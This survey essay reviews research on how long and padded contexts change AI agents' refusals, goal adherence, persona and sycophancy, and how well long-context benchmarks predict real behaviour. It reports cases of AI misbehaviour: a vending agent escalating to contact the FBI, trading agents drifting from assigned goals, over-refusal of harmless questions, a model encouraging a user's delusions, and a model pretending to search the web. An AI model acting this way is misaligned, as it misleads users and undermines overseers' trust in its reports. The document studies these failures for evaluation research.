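If a growing context were the main reason agents fail, limiting its size should prevent the failures. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. The models ordered stock by email, set prices and collected cash for up to 2,000 messages. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, but the model saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history at any time. It could save anything else in notes and a database.

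Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, but it sold nothing in at least one of its five runs. On average, every model stopped making sales before the run ended. Backlund and Petersson conclude that memory limits did not cause these breakdowns, because they found no clear link to when the 30,000-token context filled up, and sales generally stopped well after that point.

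That conclusion goes a little too far, because once the window is full, the model loses some old information every day and may not need it until weeks later. The lack of a link does rule out a sudden failure at the moment the window fills. It also shows that agents can break down while their context length stays the same.

Claude's shortest run shows how this can happen. The model believed an order had arrived when it had not, and its attempts to restock the machine failed. It also thought the business would end after ten days without sales, when the actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It sent increasingly urgent emails to executives, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued. A sliding window helped in the running-sum task because old mistakes dropped out of the context. Here the model kept writing new messages based on the same false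 belief, so the belief could remain in the context after the original mistake had dropped out.

The models in this test date from early 2025 or before. According to Epoch AI's page on the successor test, *Vending-Bench 2*, agents now run the business for a full simulated year and also face dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. The headline score is an average over five runs, so a poor score could come from mediocre results throughout or from one run that collapsed after the agent misread a single delivery.

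## How refusals and goals change with what fills the context

Accuracy scores don't show whether an agent has completed a task it should have refused, or worked competently toward a goal that nobody gave it. Some researchers therefore measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, keeps to its assigned goal and stays in its usual character. Like accuracy, these results depend on what fills the context, but they are harder to interpret because a model that can no longer do a task may appear to have refused it or abandoned its goal.

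### Refusals in padded agent tasks

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded tasks from AgentHarm, a test that gives agents harmful and harmless tasks with simulated tools. They used the easiest version, with detailed instructions, so that planning ability would matter less. The padding was random tokens, unrelated fiction, encyclopedia articles on the general subject of the task, or descriptions of other tasks that the agent had to ignore. The table shows the results as the random padding placed after the task increased to as many as 200,000 tokens.

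| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the model's limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond that |

The paper gives two inconsistent figures for Grok. The abstract lists a refusal rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but the results section reports that the rate fell by half, which would put it at about 40%. With either figure, the same padding lowered Grok's refusal rate and raised GPT-4.1-nano's.

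An agent given a harmful task can refuse it, carry it out, or try and fail. Grok's refusals dropped, but many of the lost refusals must have turned into failures, because its score on harmful tasks fell sharply along with its score on harmless ones between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, it could not complete even harmless tasks.

GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original value. Refusals and lost ability together roughly account for this. The share of tasks it did not refuse fell from 95% to 60%, a factor of 0.63. If it was also half as good at the tasks it attempted, as the harmless tasks suggest, its score would fall by a factor of 0.63 × 0.5, to 0.32 of the original. This is only a rough check, because an agent that refused partway through could still earn some credit. With 800,000 tokens of padding, the model refused less often than with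 200,000 but was even less capable. A refusal rate is therefore little use for judging this model's safety without a score on harmless tasks.

GPT-4.1-nano's scores on harmful tasks also varied with the kind of padding, and were highest with fiction, followed by encyclopedia articles, random tokens and other task descriptions. A higher score means that the agent did more of the harmful work, so fiction was the easiest padding to work with but not the safest. Some of the other task descriptions were themselves harmful requests, which may have prompted refusals. The ranking comes mainly from this one small model. Grok's scores stayed close to its unpadded score with every kind of padding until they all collapsed.

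Padding harmed both models less when it came before the task than when it came after. Padding before the task resembles a new request made late in a session. The figures in the table come from padding placed after the task, which resembles a long job that began with a single request, so they may overstate the effect on a new request.

Hadeliya and colleagues accessed some models through an intermediary that may apply its own safety filters. They used GPT-4.1-nano to judge refusals by every model except GPT-5, so it also judged its own. They suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals in long contexts.

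Newer models also decline harmless questions when the context is very long. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, about a fictional universe of 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures. As the text approached a model's limit, refusals to answer rose from 0% to between 79% and 90%. Safety training is an unlikely cause because the questions were about harmless details, such as the founding year of an imaginary guild. The models also never invented a missing fact in 5,760 attempts to make them do so. A safety test at the same length could count these refusals as good behavior. This effect may not explain GPT-4.1-nano's refusals, which rose when the context was only a fifth of the model's advertised maximum.

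### Documents related to the request

In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied requests about the text in the context. Their workers collected web documents on sensitive subjects and wrote an instruction for each that might lead to an unsafe answer. The 1,543 cases averaged 5,424 words. All 16 models, most of them from 2024, gave safe answers less often with the document than with the instruction alone. GPT-4o's rate of safe answers fell from 73.7% to 40.4%.

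Part of this drop comes from the scoring. With a document, a case counted as safe only if the model answered safely both when the instruction came before the text and when it came after. Without a document, one safe answer was enough. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered safely 89.9% of the time without a document, so two independent tries would both be safe 80.8% of the time. Its actual rate with a document was 77.7%, so the scoring could explain most of its drop. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives 55%, but the actual rate was 13.4%.

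A separate experiment avoids this problem by comparing contexts of equal length. Lu, Cheng and colleagues paired each of 400 instructions with random words, a document on a different safety issue, or its own related document. All four models they tested were least safe with the related document, and about equally safe with random words and the unrelated document. The difference was clear for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but small for the two Llama 3.1 models.

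They also varied the length of the context, starting with the passages most relevant to the instruction and then adding less relevant ones. Safety in the GPT-4o models dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then hardly changed. In the Llama models it kept falling as the context grew, even though the added text was less and less relevant. Relevance therefore seems to matter more for the GPT-4o models and length more for the Llama models.

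Relevance may affect safety scores partly because it changes what the model is able to do. Some instructions ask the model to summarize or rewrite the document, and a model given an unrelated document has nothing unsafe to summarize. Its answer then counts as safe although it refused nothing. Even so, people usually ask about the text they supply, so a safety test padded with unrelated material could make a model like GPT-4o look safer than it would be in use.

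### Measuring drift from a goal

An agent may also accept its task and then gradually stop pursuing the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift. They measured it in an agent that buys and sells stocks for a simulated investment fund over a series of quarters. The system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of the context, gives the agent a goal such as minimizing the emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Some stocks suit this goal, and the rest suit a competing goal such as profit.

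The score compares each run with a baseline run in which nothing pushes the agent off course. Let φ be the share of the available budget that the agent puts into stocks that suit its assigned goal. Then

drift through actions = φ(baseline) − φ(test), or 0 if the result is negative

If the agent invests 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline run and 60% in the test, its drift is 0.2. A second score, drift through inaction, measures how much more of the wrong stock the agent still holds at the end of the test than at the end of the baseline run. Both scores are somewhat sensitive to noise. If half the runs came out 0.1 above the baseline and half 0.1 below it, the average drift would be 0.05, even though the agent had not drifted overall.

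Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In one setting, the agents received news articles and emails that argued for the competing goal without ordering them to change. With a plain system prompt, drift through actions ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the assigned goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. A more emphatic prompt nearly eliminated this drift.

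The emphatic prompt did not fully prevent drift when it told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. All the models drifted more after a longer profit phase, mostly by failing to sell their old stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, and its purchases never showed drift in 240 runs.

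### Distance from the instruction or the agent's own example

A longer profit phase puts more text between the agent and its original instruction, and it also gives the agent more examples of itself buying the wrong stocks. Arike and colleagues tried to separate these two effects.

To test the effect of distance, researchers replaced the whole profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. The agents then faced the usual pressure toward profit. Drift was much lower than after a real profit phase and rose only slightly with length, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell old stocks. A test padded to the same length with this neutral filler would therefore have missed most of the drift.

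To test the influence of earlier actions, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these turns. The models that had drifted most in the original setting also tended to drift most here, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant. They call the result only suggestive. Later in the paper, they nevertheless describe pattern-matching, or copying the behavior already in the context, as the main mechanism.

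The maximum drift score can also be misleading. An agent that copies random strings can't call its trading tools, so it buys nothing and receives that score because it has broken down, not because it has decided to pursue profit. The experiment shows that agents may imitate even nonsense when it appears as their own work, but it doesn't show that they take up a new goal this way. The imitation resembles a result from Sinha and colleagues, whose models made more mistakes after a history of wrong sums.

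Arike and colleagues also swapped the records of two models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profit phase than from its own. When Sonnet continued from GPT-4o mini's profit phase, it bought some of the wrong stocks for the first time. Most of these differences were not statistically significant either, but they led to a larger experiment on newer models.

### Taking over from a weaker agent

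Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulation with an even more explicit system prompt. Their score describes the portfolio at one moment instead of adding up purchases over time. Write S for the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal, M for the money in the others, and T for the total. Then

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M)/T

An agent with 70% of its money in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3. This version lets an agent recover completely by correcting its portfolio.

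Every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of direct pressure. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models continue for ten quarters from the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. In a third test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, then continued after the researchers edited its system prompt to call for low emissions.

| Model | Direct pressure | After GPT-4o mini's drift | After its own record, with the goal reversed |
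|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | No drift | Recovered | Followed the new goal |
| GPT-5 mini | No drift | Recovered | Followed the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No drift | Took over the drift | Followed the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | No drift | Knew the goal, often fell short | Usually followed the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | No drift | Took over the drift | Kept the old goal |

These models looked equally reliable in the first column alone, but their results differed with the prefilled record. GPT-5.1 was the most resistant. In a harder version, GPT-4o mini pursued a temporary goal for 32 quarters, then failed to return to the main one over the next ten. GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently corrected the portfolio within ten quarters.

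"Taking over the drift" covers two different failures. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the portfolio worse after they took control. In the harder version, most models evidently understood the goal, since they put new money into the right stocks, but they did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. GPT-5 mini also no longer recovered fully when the prompt did not state that the budget included stocks already held.

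The takeover test under direct pressure used a single GPT-4o mini record, repeated with ten random variations of what came next, so the results may partly reflect that record. The effect was also weaker in a second simulation, in which the agent ranked emergency room patients. Only Qwen3-235B failed to recover well there after taking over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted under pressure. Menon and colleagues think the simpler choices made recovery easier. The second simulation is also harder to interpret because its assigned goal was to put insured patients first, so an agent that moves the sickest patients to the front is scored as drifting.

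### What these records say about a model's own history

The experiments on goals used several kinds of earlier record, and each answers a different question about an agent deep in its own work.

| Earlier record | What the test can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One repeated token | Whether distance from the instruction is enough to cause drift | The effect of anything the agent did |
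| Random strings in the agent's turns | Whether the agent copies the form of its supposed earlier turns | Whether it would copy sensible steps toward another goal |
| The agent's own temporary phase | Whether it can leave a course that it followed itself | Which part of the record holds it back |
| A weaker agent's drift | Whether it corrects a course that another agent got wrong | Whether it would reach that point by itself |
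| Its own record, with the goal reversed | Whether it abandons its past course when the instruction changes | Whether it notices its own mistakes |

The agent's own temporary phase is closest to an organic context, because the tested agent made the trades itself. But Arike and colleagues reran steps until the agent had more than 95% of its money in profit stocks, which removed the less orderly histories that would have occurred naturally.

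The takeover test has a strong model continue a record that has already drifted from the goal, a situation the model may never create for itself. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B all kept to their goal for 30 quarters when they wrote the record themselves. The takeover result is therefore more relevant to systems in which one agent hands its work to another or a user switches models partway through a job.

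The takeover test also can't replace a test on the model's own record. In the takeover test, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed GPT-4o mini off course, but in the reversal test it dropped its own earlier course as soon as the prompt changed. However, the model in the reversal test had done nothing wrong before the goal changed, so the two tests differ in more than who wrote the record. Finding out whether authorship matters would require giving a model equally bad records from itself and from another model, which none of these experiments did. Some models can detect inserted turns, so the effect of authorship could vary between models.

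### The subject of a conversation

Models also have a default persona, the helpful and rather cautious assistant that their developers train them to be. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured departures from this persona in three open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes, while it answered as itself and while it played many roles, such as a ghost or a lawyer. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the assistant to get a direction. A reply's position along this direction indicates how much the model is acting as its usual self.

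They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed within their normal range during coding and writing help, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users. Conversations on all four subjects had the same maximum length, so the number of turns doesn't explain the difference.

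Lu, Gallagher and colleagues conclude that the language model's position depends mostly on the latest user message and less on its previous position. A statistical model based on the meaning of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the language model in its usual role, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away from that role.

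This probably overstates the role of a single message. The analysis combined all four subjects, and one message is often enough to tell a therapy conversation from a coding one. The message could therefore predict the position well even if the whole conversation had caused it. A user's tenth message also depends on the nine replies before it. The experiment used at most 15 turns, so it is weak evidence about contexts of 100,000 tokens.

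As it drifted in one conversation, Qwen 3 32B increasingly encouraged a simulated user who believed they were uncovering AI sentience, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. When the researchers replayed the same user messages but kept the model's activations within their normal range, the replies were more measured. This is better evidence than a correlation would be that the drift in activations contributes to the behavior.

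### Real sessions compared with filler

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, compared real work with filler. They collected 57 long sessions with coding agents, stopped them at various points, and asked an unrelated question, such as what the model's favorite programming language was. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length, divided into the same turns. A judge model rated how closely each answer fitted the usual assistant persona, from 0 to 3.

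In the main comparison, 23 models read the same Claude Code session. For 17 of them, ratings after the session differed from ratings after the filler by at least 0.30 points. Typically, a model that denied having preferences after the filler would name Python after the session. The final question was the same in both cases, so the latest message cannot fully explain a model's persona.

Something about real agent work in general seems to change the model's manner. Length is a poor explanation, because across the 57 sessions the change was already present at the first point measured and declined slightly afterward. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work had a similar effect, but text without content did not, so a test with filler would not reveal the change.

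The size of the shift is much less certain. For Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge found an average difference of only 0.165 points across the sessions, and five judges from different families disagreed on its direction. Measurements that need no judge are more convincing. When asked for only a single command, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically wrote almost seven times as much after the main session as after filler. Newer models vary widely. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

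Most of the models in the main comparison read work that another model had done. Ding and colleagues say they have not tested how far each of the 23 models would shift after a session of its own.

One experiment with ordinary users does include a model's own replies in its context. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students each use GPT-4.1 mini for two weeks in a single continuing chat. The chats averaged about 34,000 tokens. The researchers then asked five models for advice about personal conflicts in which the person asking had been in the wrong, and counted the answers that did not suggest that person was at fault. Each model answered without context, after a student's real chat, after a stitched history of the same length, and after a short profile drawn from the real chat.

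The real chats raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of uncritical answers by 12 points and the stitched histories raised it by 9, so most of the increase did not require any information about the user. Llama 4 Scout's rate rose by 25 and 15 points. That comparison is less reliable because Llama produced nonsense after 38% of the real chats and 55% of the stitched ones, and Jain and colleagues had to leave those responses out.

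The short profiles had by far the largest effect on Gemini (45 points) and on Claude Sonnet 4 (33 points, compared with 2 for the full chat). A few remarks about the user had a larger effect than tens of thousands of tokens of conversation, though the profiles also came with an instruction to personalize the answer. GPT-4.1 mini, which had written the replies in these chats, became uncritical 4 points more often after the full chat and 16 points more often after the profile. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either.

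## How well each kind of test predicts behavior elsewhere

A long-context test score could help predict three things: whether one model will do better than another, how often a model will succeed, and how it will fail. The ranking is enough for choosing between two models, but deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised requires the success rate, and designing safeguards requires knowing the kinds of failure. A test can predict one of these well and the others badly. If every model scored 30 points lower in use than on a test, the test would rank the models correctly but overstate their success rates. Two models with the same score on Chroma's distractor test could also fail differently, one by declining to answer and the other by confidently giving wrong answers.

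### Needle tests and realistic document tasks

The broadest evidence, from *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), is about rankings. *HELMET* tested 59 models at up to 128,000 tokens on seven categories of task. Six resemble real uses: answering questions from retrieved passages, answering with citations, sorting search results by relevance, learning to classify text from many examples, answering questions about long documents, and summarizing. The seventh, recall, consists of harder needle tests.

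One study used rank correlation to compare how different tests ranked 35 instruction-following models at 128,000 tokens. A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

| Predictor | Learning from examples | Citations | Sorting results | Long documents | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
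| Needle among essays | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RULER, needle among similar needles | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| RULER, several values for one key | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| RULER, all tasks | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| HELMET's recall tasks | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Questions on retrieved passages | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

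The ordinary needle test was the worst predictor, mainly because most models scored near 100% or near zero, so it could barely distinguish between them. Surrounding the needle with similar needles spread the scores out. HELMET's own recall tasks were the best predictors among the synthetic tests, but Yen and colleagues had picked them partly because they correlated well with the realistic tasks, so their correlation of 0.77 is probably a little high.

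Yen and colleagues conclude that simple synthetic tasks predict real-world performance poorly. That is somewhat harsh for rankings, because the realistic tasks don't predict one another much better. Summarization's correlation with the other four categories in the table averages about 0.73. RULER's average with the same four is also about 0.73, and the ordinary needle test's is 0.67. Learning from examples correlates weakly with almost everything, which pulls all the averages down.

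For two models tested at 128,000 tokens, recall scores did not predict how well they answered with citations. Llama 3.1 8B scored 95.2 on the recall tasks but 2.9 on answers with citations. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly lower on recall, at 91.0, but 43.6 on citations.

Nearly all the models tested in HELMET date from 2024 or earlier. The ordinary needle test is probably even less useful for ranking current models, since more of them get perfect scores.

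### A correlation from twelve models

Yang and colleagues report a higher figure for LongBioBench, their test that hides one biography among others. Its scores had a correlation of 0.853 with HELMET's across 12 models at 128,000 tokens. They also give a figure of 0.559, which according to their text is the correlation between LongBioBench and RULER, not between RULER and HELMET. The two figures therefore suggest that LongBioBench resembles HELMET more than it resembles RULER, but they are not evidence that LongBioBench predicts realistic tasks better than RULER does.

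Twelve models are also too few to measure a correlation precisely. The usual method converts the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n models, or 1/3 for 12. For r = 0.853, z is 1.27. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.65, to either side, and converting its ends back gives correlations of about 0.55 and 0.96. For r = 0.559, the interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.86. The calculation also treats the models as independent, although models from one family tend to have similar strengths, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

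HELMET and LongBioBench predict performance on document tasks, in which the tester supplies all the text and the model answers once. Neither study validates a test against organic contexts.

### Why better models raise the correlation

Two tests can correlate well across models because stronger models do better on both. Suppose each score is the sum of general ability, which both tests share, and a part specific to the test, and that the specific parts are unrelated to general ability and to each other. If general ability has a variance of V among the models and each specific part has a variance of S, the correlation is V/(V + S). With V = 7 and S = 3, it is 0.7. Among a few leading models, V might be only 1, which would lower the correlation to 0.25 if S stayed at 3. HELMET's models range from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, while most people choosing a model compare a few of similar strength.

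A tester can reduce this problem by comparing each model with itself. Xu, Ye and Ren (2024), in *Stress-Testing Long-Context Language Models with Lifelong ICL and Task Haystack*, gave models a series of classification tasks, each with instructions and a few examples, and then tested them on one of those tasks. A model passes if its accuracy is not significantly worse than when it sees that task alone. All 14 models were nearly perfect on the ordinary needle test, but even the best two, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, passed this one only 85% of the time on average.

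This measure can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. In contexts of about 4,000 tokens, a version of Llama 2 7B passed every time with an accuracy of 60.0%, while GPT-4o passed 86.3% of the time with an accuracy of 87.4%. Average accuracy can also hide losses. At 32,000 tokens, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate in the long series than on the tasks alone, yet it still failed the comparison in 11% of cases.

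Rankings are least informative about rare failures. If a model does something harmful in one session out of 1,000, a test with 500 sessions has a 61% chance of missing it. Even if it happens once in the test, it will barely change the model's average score.

### Long-context tests and agent tests

In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 496 agent tasks, with the tools for every kind of task available at once, and three tests of long single prompts: HELMET, MRCR and LongBench v2, which covers documents, dialogue and code. Scores on the long-prompt tests correlated weakly with scores on the agent tasks overall, and hardly at all for coding or tool use. Only MRCR and the reasoning tasks had a moderate correlation. They conclude that long-context ability in static tests transfers poorly to agents.

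However, they correlated the absolute differences between pairs of models. If "absolute" has its usual mathematical meaning, this measure shows how far apart two models are but not which scored higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest MRCR score and the lowest score on the reasoning tasks, which could count as agreement under this measure because the model stood apart on both. Ordinary rank correlations, calculated from the scores that Li, Ming and colleagues published, give a different result.

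| Agent test | Task | Correlation with HELMET | Correlation with MRCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 0.56 | −0.02 |
| WebVoyager | Everyday web tasks | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| MathHay | Calculations from long documents | −0.35 | −0.19 |
| Tau2-Bench | Customer service | 0.22 | −0.30 |
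| MCP-Bench | Tasks that need several software tools | 0.35 | 0.09 |

With only ten models, correlations between about −0.63 and 0.63 could easily be chance. HELMET scores predicted how the models ranked on coding and everyday web tasks fairly well, while MRCR scores did not clearly predict anything. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 33.3 on MRCR and fixed 56% of the bugs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.0 and fixed 26%. HELMET may predict better because its tasks are more varied, which could make it a better measure of general ability. Its high correlations therefore don't show that long-context skill is what matters in coding.

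Success rates did not transfer reliably even between two versions of the same agent test. When Li, Ming and colleagues supplied only the tools that a task needed, GPT-5 scored 45.0% on BrowseComp and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 16.2%. With all the tools available, GPT-5 fell to 27.4% and Claude rose to 23.1%. The length of the tool descriptions was probably a minor factor, since cutting them from 42,000 tokens to 24,000 barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on tool-use tasks. But in the customer service tasks, about 40% of that model's tool calls went to tools meant for other kinds of tasks. It could not have made this mistake in a context padded with essays, because essays add no tools to call.

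*TrajLong* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five versions of one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that differed in a single stage of training, which reduced the influence of general ability. MRCR scores correlated at 0.72 with BrowseComp scores but negatively with scores on two coding tests. Scores on a test of combining evidence from many documents correlated at 0.70 with SWE-bench Verified scores. These results fit the idea that different agent tasks need different long-context skills, but two random rankings of five have a correlation of at least 0.7, positive or negative, about 23% of the time, and *TrajLong* examined dozens of pairs of tests. Four of the five versions also scored between 66.0% and 67.6% on SWE-bench Verified, so their order on that test is probably mostly noise.

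*AMA-Bench* (2026) tests six methods for storing and recalling an agent's history, all with the same model, Qwen3-32B. It compares each method's accuracy on questions about agent histories with its success rate on the tasks themselves. In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, the six methods ranked in the same order on both measures. In Spider2, a set of database tasks, only two neighboring methods swapped places. Because every method used the same model, general ability can't explain this agreement. But the best method answered 40.4% of the questions correctly and completed 51.5% of the tasks in TextWorld, compared with 57.4% and 26.2% in Spider2. Accuracy on the questions therefore predicted the ranking of methods well within each set of tasks, but it was a poor predictor of success rates across the two sets.

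Researchers disagree about whether agent behavior can be predicted without running agents. *PACE* (2026) proposes replacing agent tests with individual questions selected from cheaper tests, because fixing software depends on planning, writing code and checking it, which those tests already measure. *AgentLongBench* (2026) argues that finding facts in joined documents misses the core of agent work, where the context develops from the agent's own decisions. Both could be right, since measuring shared skills may be enough to rank agents even if it shows little about how an agent goes wrong late in a session.

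### Forecasts checked against real conversations

OpenAI has come closest to checking a test against organic contexts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the same grader measured how often each kind occurred in new conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

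Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of behavior and release. This figure has the same weakness as correlations across models of very different ability, because common kinds of misbehavior tend to stay more common than rare ones. For GPT-5.4, assuming the previous model's rates worked about as well as the simulation, which was better for 11 of the 20 behaviors but not on average.

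It was more useful when behavior changed. For behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. (This comparison covers only the behaviors that both methods measure.)

Williams and colleagues made their largest error in predicting how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the real product.

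They also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own release and from GPT-5.2's, using the same test software. Switching between the two sets changed the rates by a factor of at most about 2.5, so conversations containing another model's replies were an acceptable substitute here. However, the two models are closely related, and the study did not include padded contexts. The forecasts also cover ordinary chats without attached files, so they are weak evidence about behavior in a coding session with 100,000 tokens of tool output.

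When the new model is an agent, it may run commands whose results nobody recorded. In an experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another model simulated these results. When that model had access to the original session, a copy of the code and other aids, a judge model mistook the simulated endings for the real ones 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the aids, the figure was 11.6%. This is good evidence that the endings looked realistic, but weaker evidence that the agent would behave the same way in use.

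### The case for padded tests

Padded tests avoid many of these difficulties. The tester can change one feature at a time, so a difference in the score has few possible causes. The tester also knows the right answer in advance, so no judge model is needed to grade the replies.

Needle tests are also cheap. Li, Ming and colleagues estimate that running GPT-5 once through their 496 agent tasks cost $342. At the input price they list, 100 needle prompts of 100,000 tokens each would cost $12.50.

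Padded tests also don't require private data. Researchers outside OpenAI can't obtain its recent conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent conversations.

Yen and colleagues still recommend synthetic recall tasks as a quick check during development, despite their doubts about what these tasks predict. That seems right, because a model that can't find a plainly worded fact among essays has a problem worth investigating before running more realistic tests. A pass is much less informative. Even a failure needs careful interpretation, since irrelevant text made Serval's counter fail on a task that the model otherwise did without counting errors.

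### An experiment that would compare the fills

Testers could compare the different kinds of fill directly by taking long real sessions, keeping each user's final request, and replacing the history before it with each kind of fill at equal length. They would then compare the model's answers after each kind of fill with its answers after the true history.

In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a similar, small test with role-playing chatbots. They took five real conversations and had the chatbot's side rewritten in two versions, one vivid and one dull and repetitive, while keeping the user's messages and the events of the story the same. Four models then wrote the next reply at 20 points in each conversation. Their average score was 4.64 out of 5 after the vivid history and 4.30 after the dull one. The gap was much larger for some models than for others, at 0.57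 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.10 for GPT-5.1.

The scores also depended on which history the judge model saw. The replies written after the dull history averaged 4.30 when Zhu and colleagues showed the judge that history, but 3.85 when they showed it the vivid one instead. A larger experiment should therefore give the judge the same material in every condition.

One useful set of conditions would add a single feature at a time, as far as possible.

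| History before the final request | What a comparison with the row above would test |
|---|---|
| None | – |
| One repeated sentence | Length with almost no content |
| Unrelated essays | Meaningful prose |
| Unrelated sessions joined together | Dialogue, tool output and other people's tasks |
| Another model's session on the same task | Related material, including outdated versions |
| The true history | The tested model's own choices and mistakes |

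All the histories except the first would have the same length and the same division into turns. The tester would run several models and compare their results on each fill with their results on the true history, checking whether the models rank in the same order, fail equally often, and fail on the same requests and in the same way.

The number of sessions depends on the size of the difference that matters. Suppose a model fails on 10% of requests after the true history and 15% after essays. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of sessions needed in each condition is roughly

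n = 7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 683

A slightly more exact formula gives about 690 sessions. At 120,000 tokens per session, the five long conditions would use 414 million input tokens, which would cost about $520 at GPT-5's listed price. Obtaining that many suitable sessions would be much harder than paying for the computation.

Using the same sessions in every condition could reduce the number needed. If 8% of requests failed only after the essays and 3% failed only after the true history, about 340 sessions would be enough to detect the difference. Rare failures require far more sessions. If each condition uses different sessions, distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 1.5% takes about 7,700 per condition.

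The experiment could not separate the history from the request that grew out of it. The real sessions with several user turns that *PersonaForge* (2026) analyzes averaged 99.3 tool calls, and users pointed out errors in 38.7% of these sessions. A message such as "that still fails" makes no sense after a collection of essays. The tester could add the missing facts to the request in every condition, but this would change the user's request, and a model given the true history would see those facts twice.

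Using only requests that make sense on their own would avoid this, but it would also select the cases where the history matters least. Huang and colleagues found that in real chats, keeping only the latest exchange often preserved answer quality while using about an eighth of the context.

A tester who replaces the whole history also can't tell which part of it caused a change. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li and colleagues edited single replies in conversations that had gone badly. Most of them were sensitive to some edit, but only at certain points, so finding those points would take further runs that change one turn at a time.

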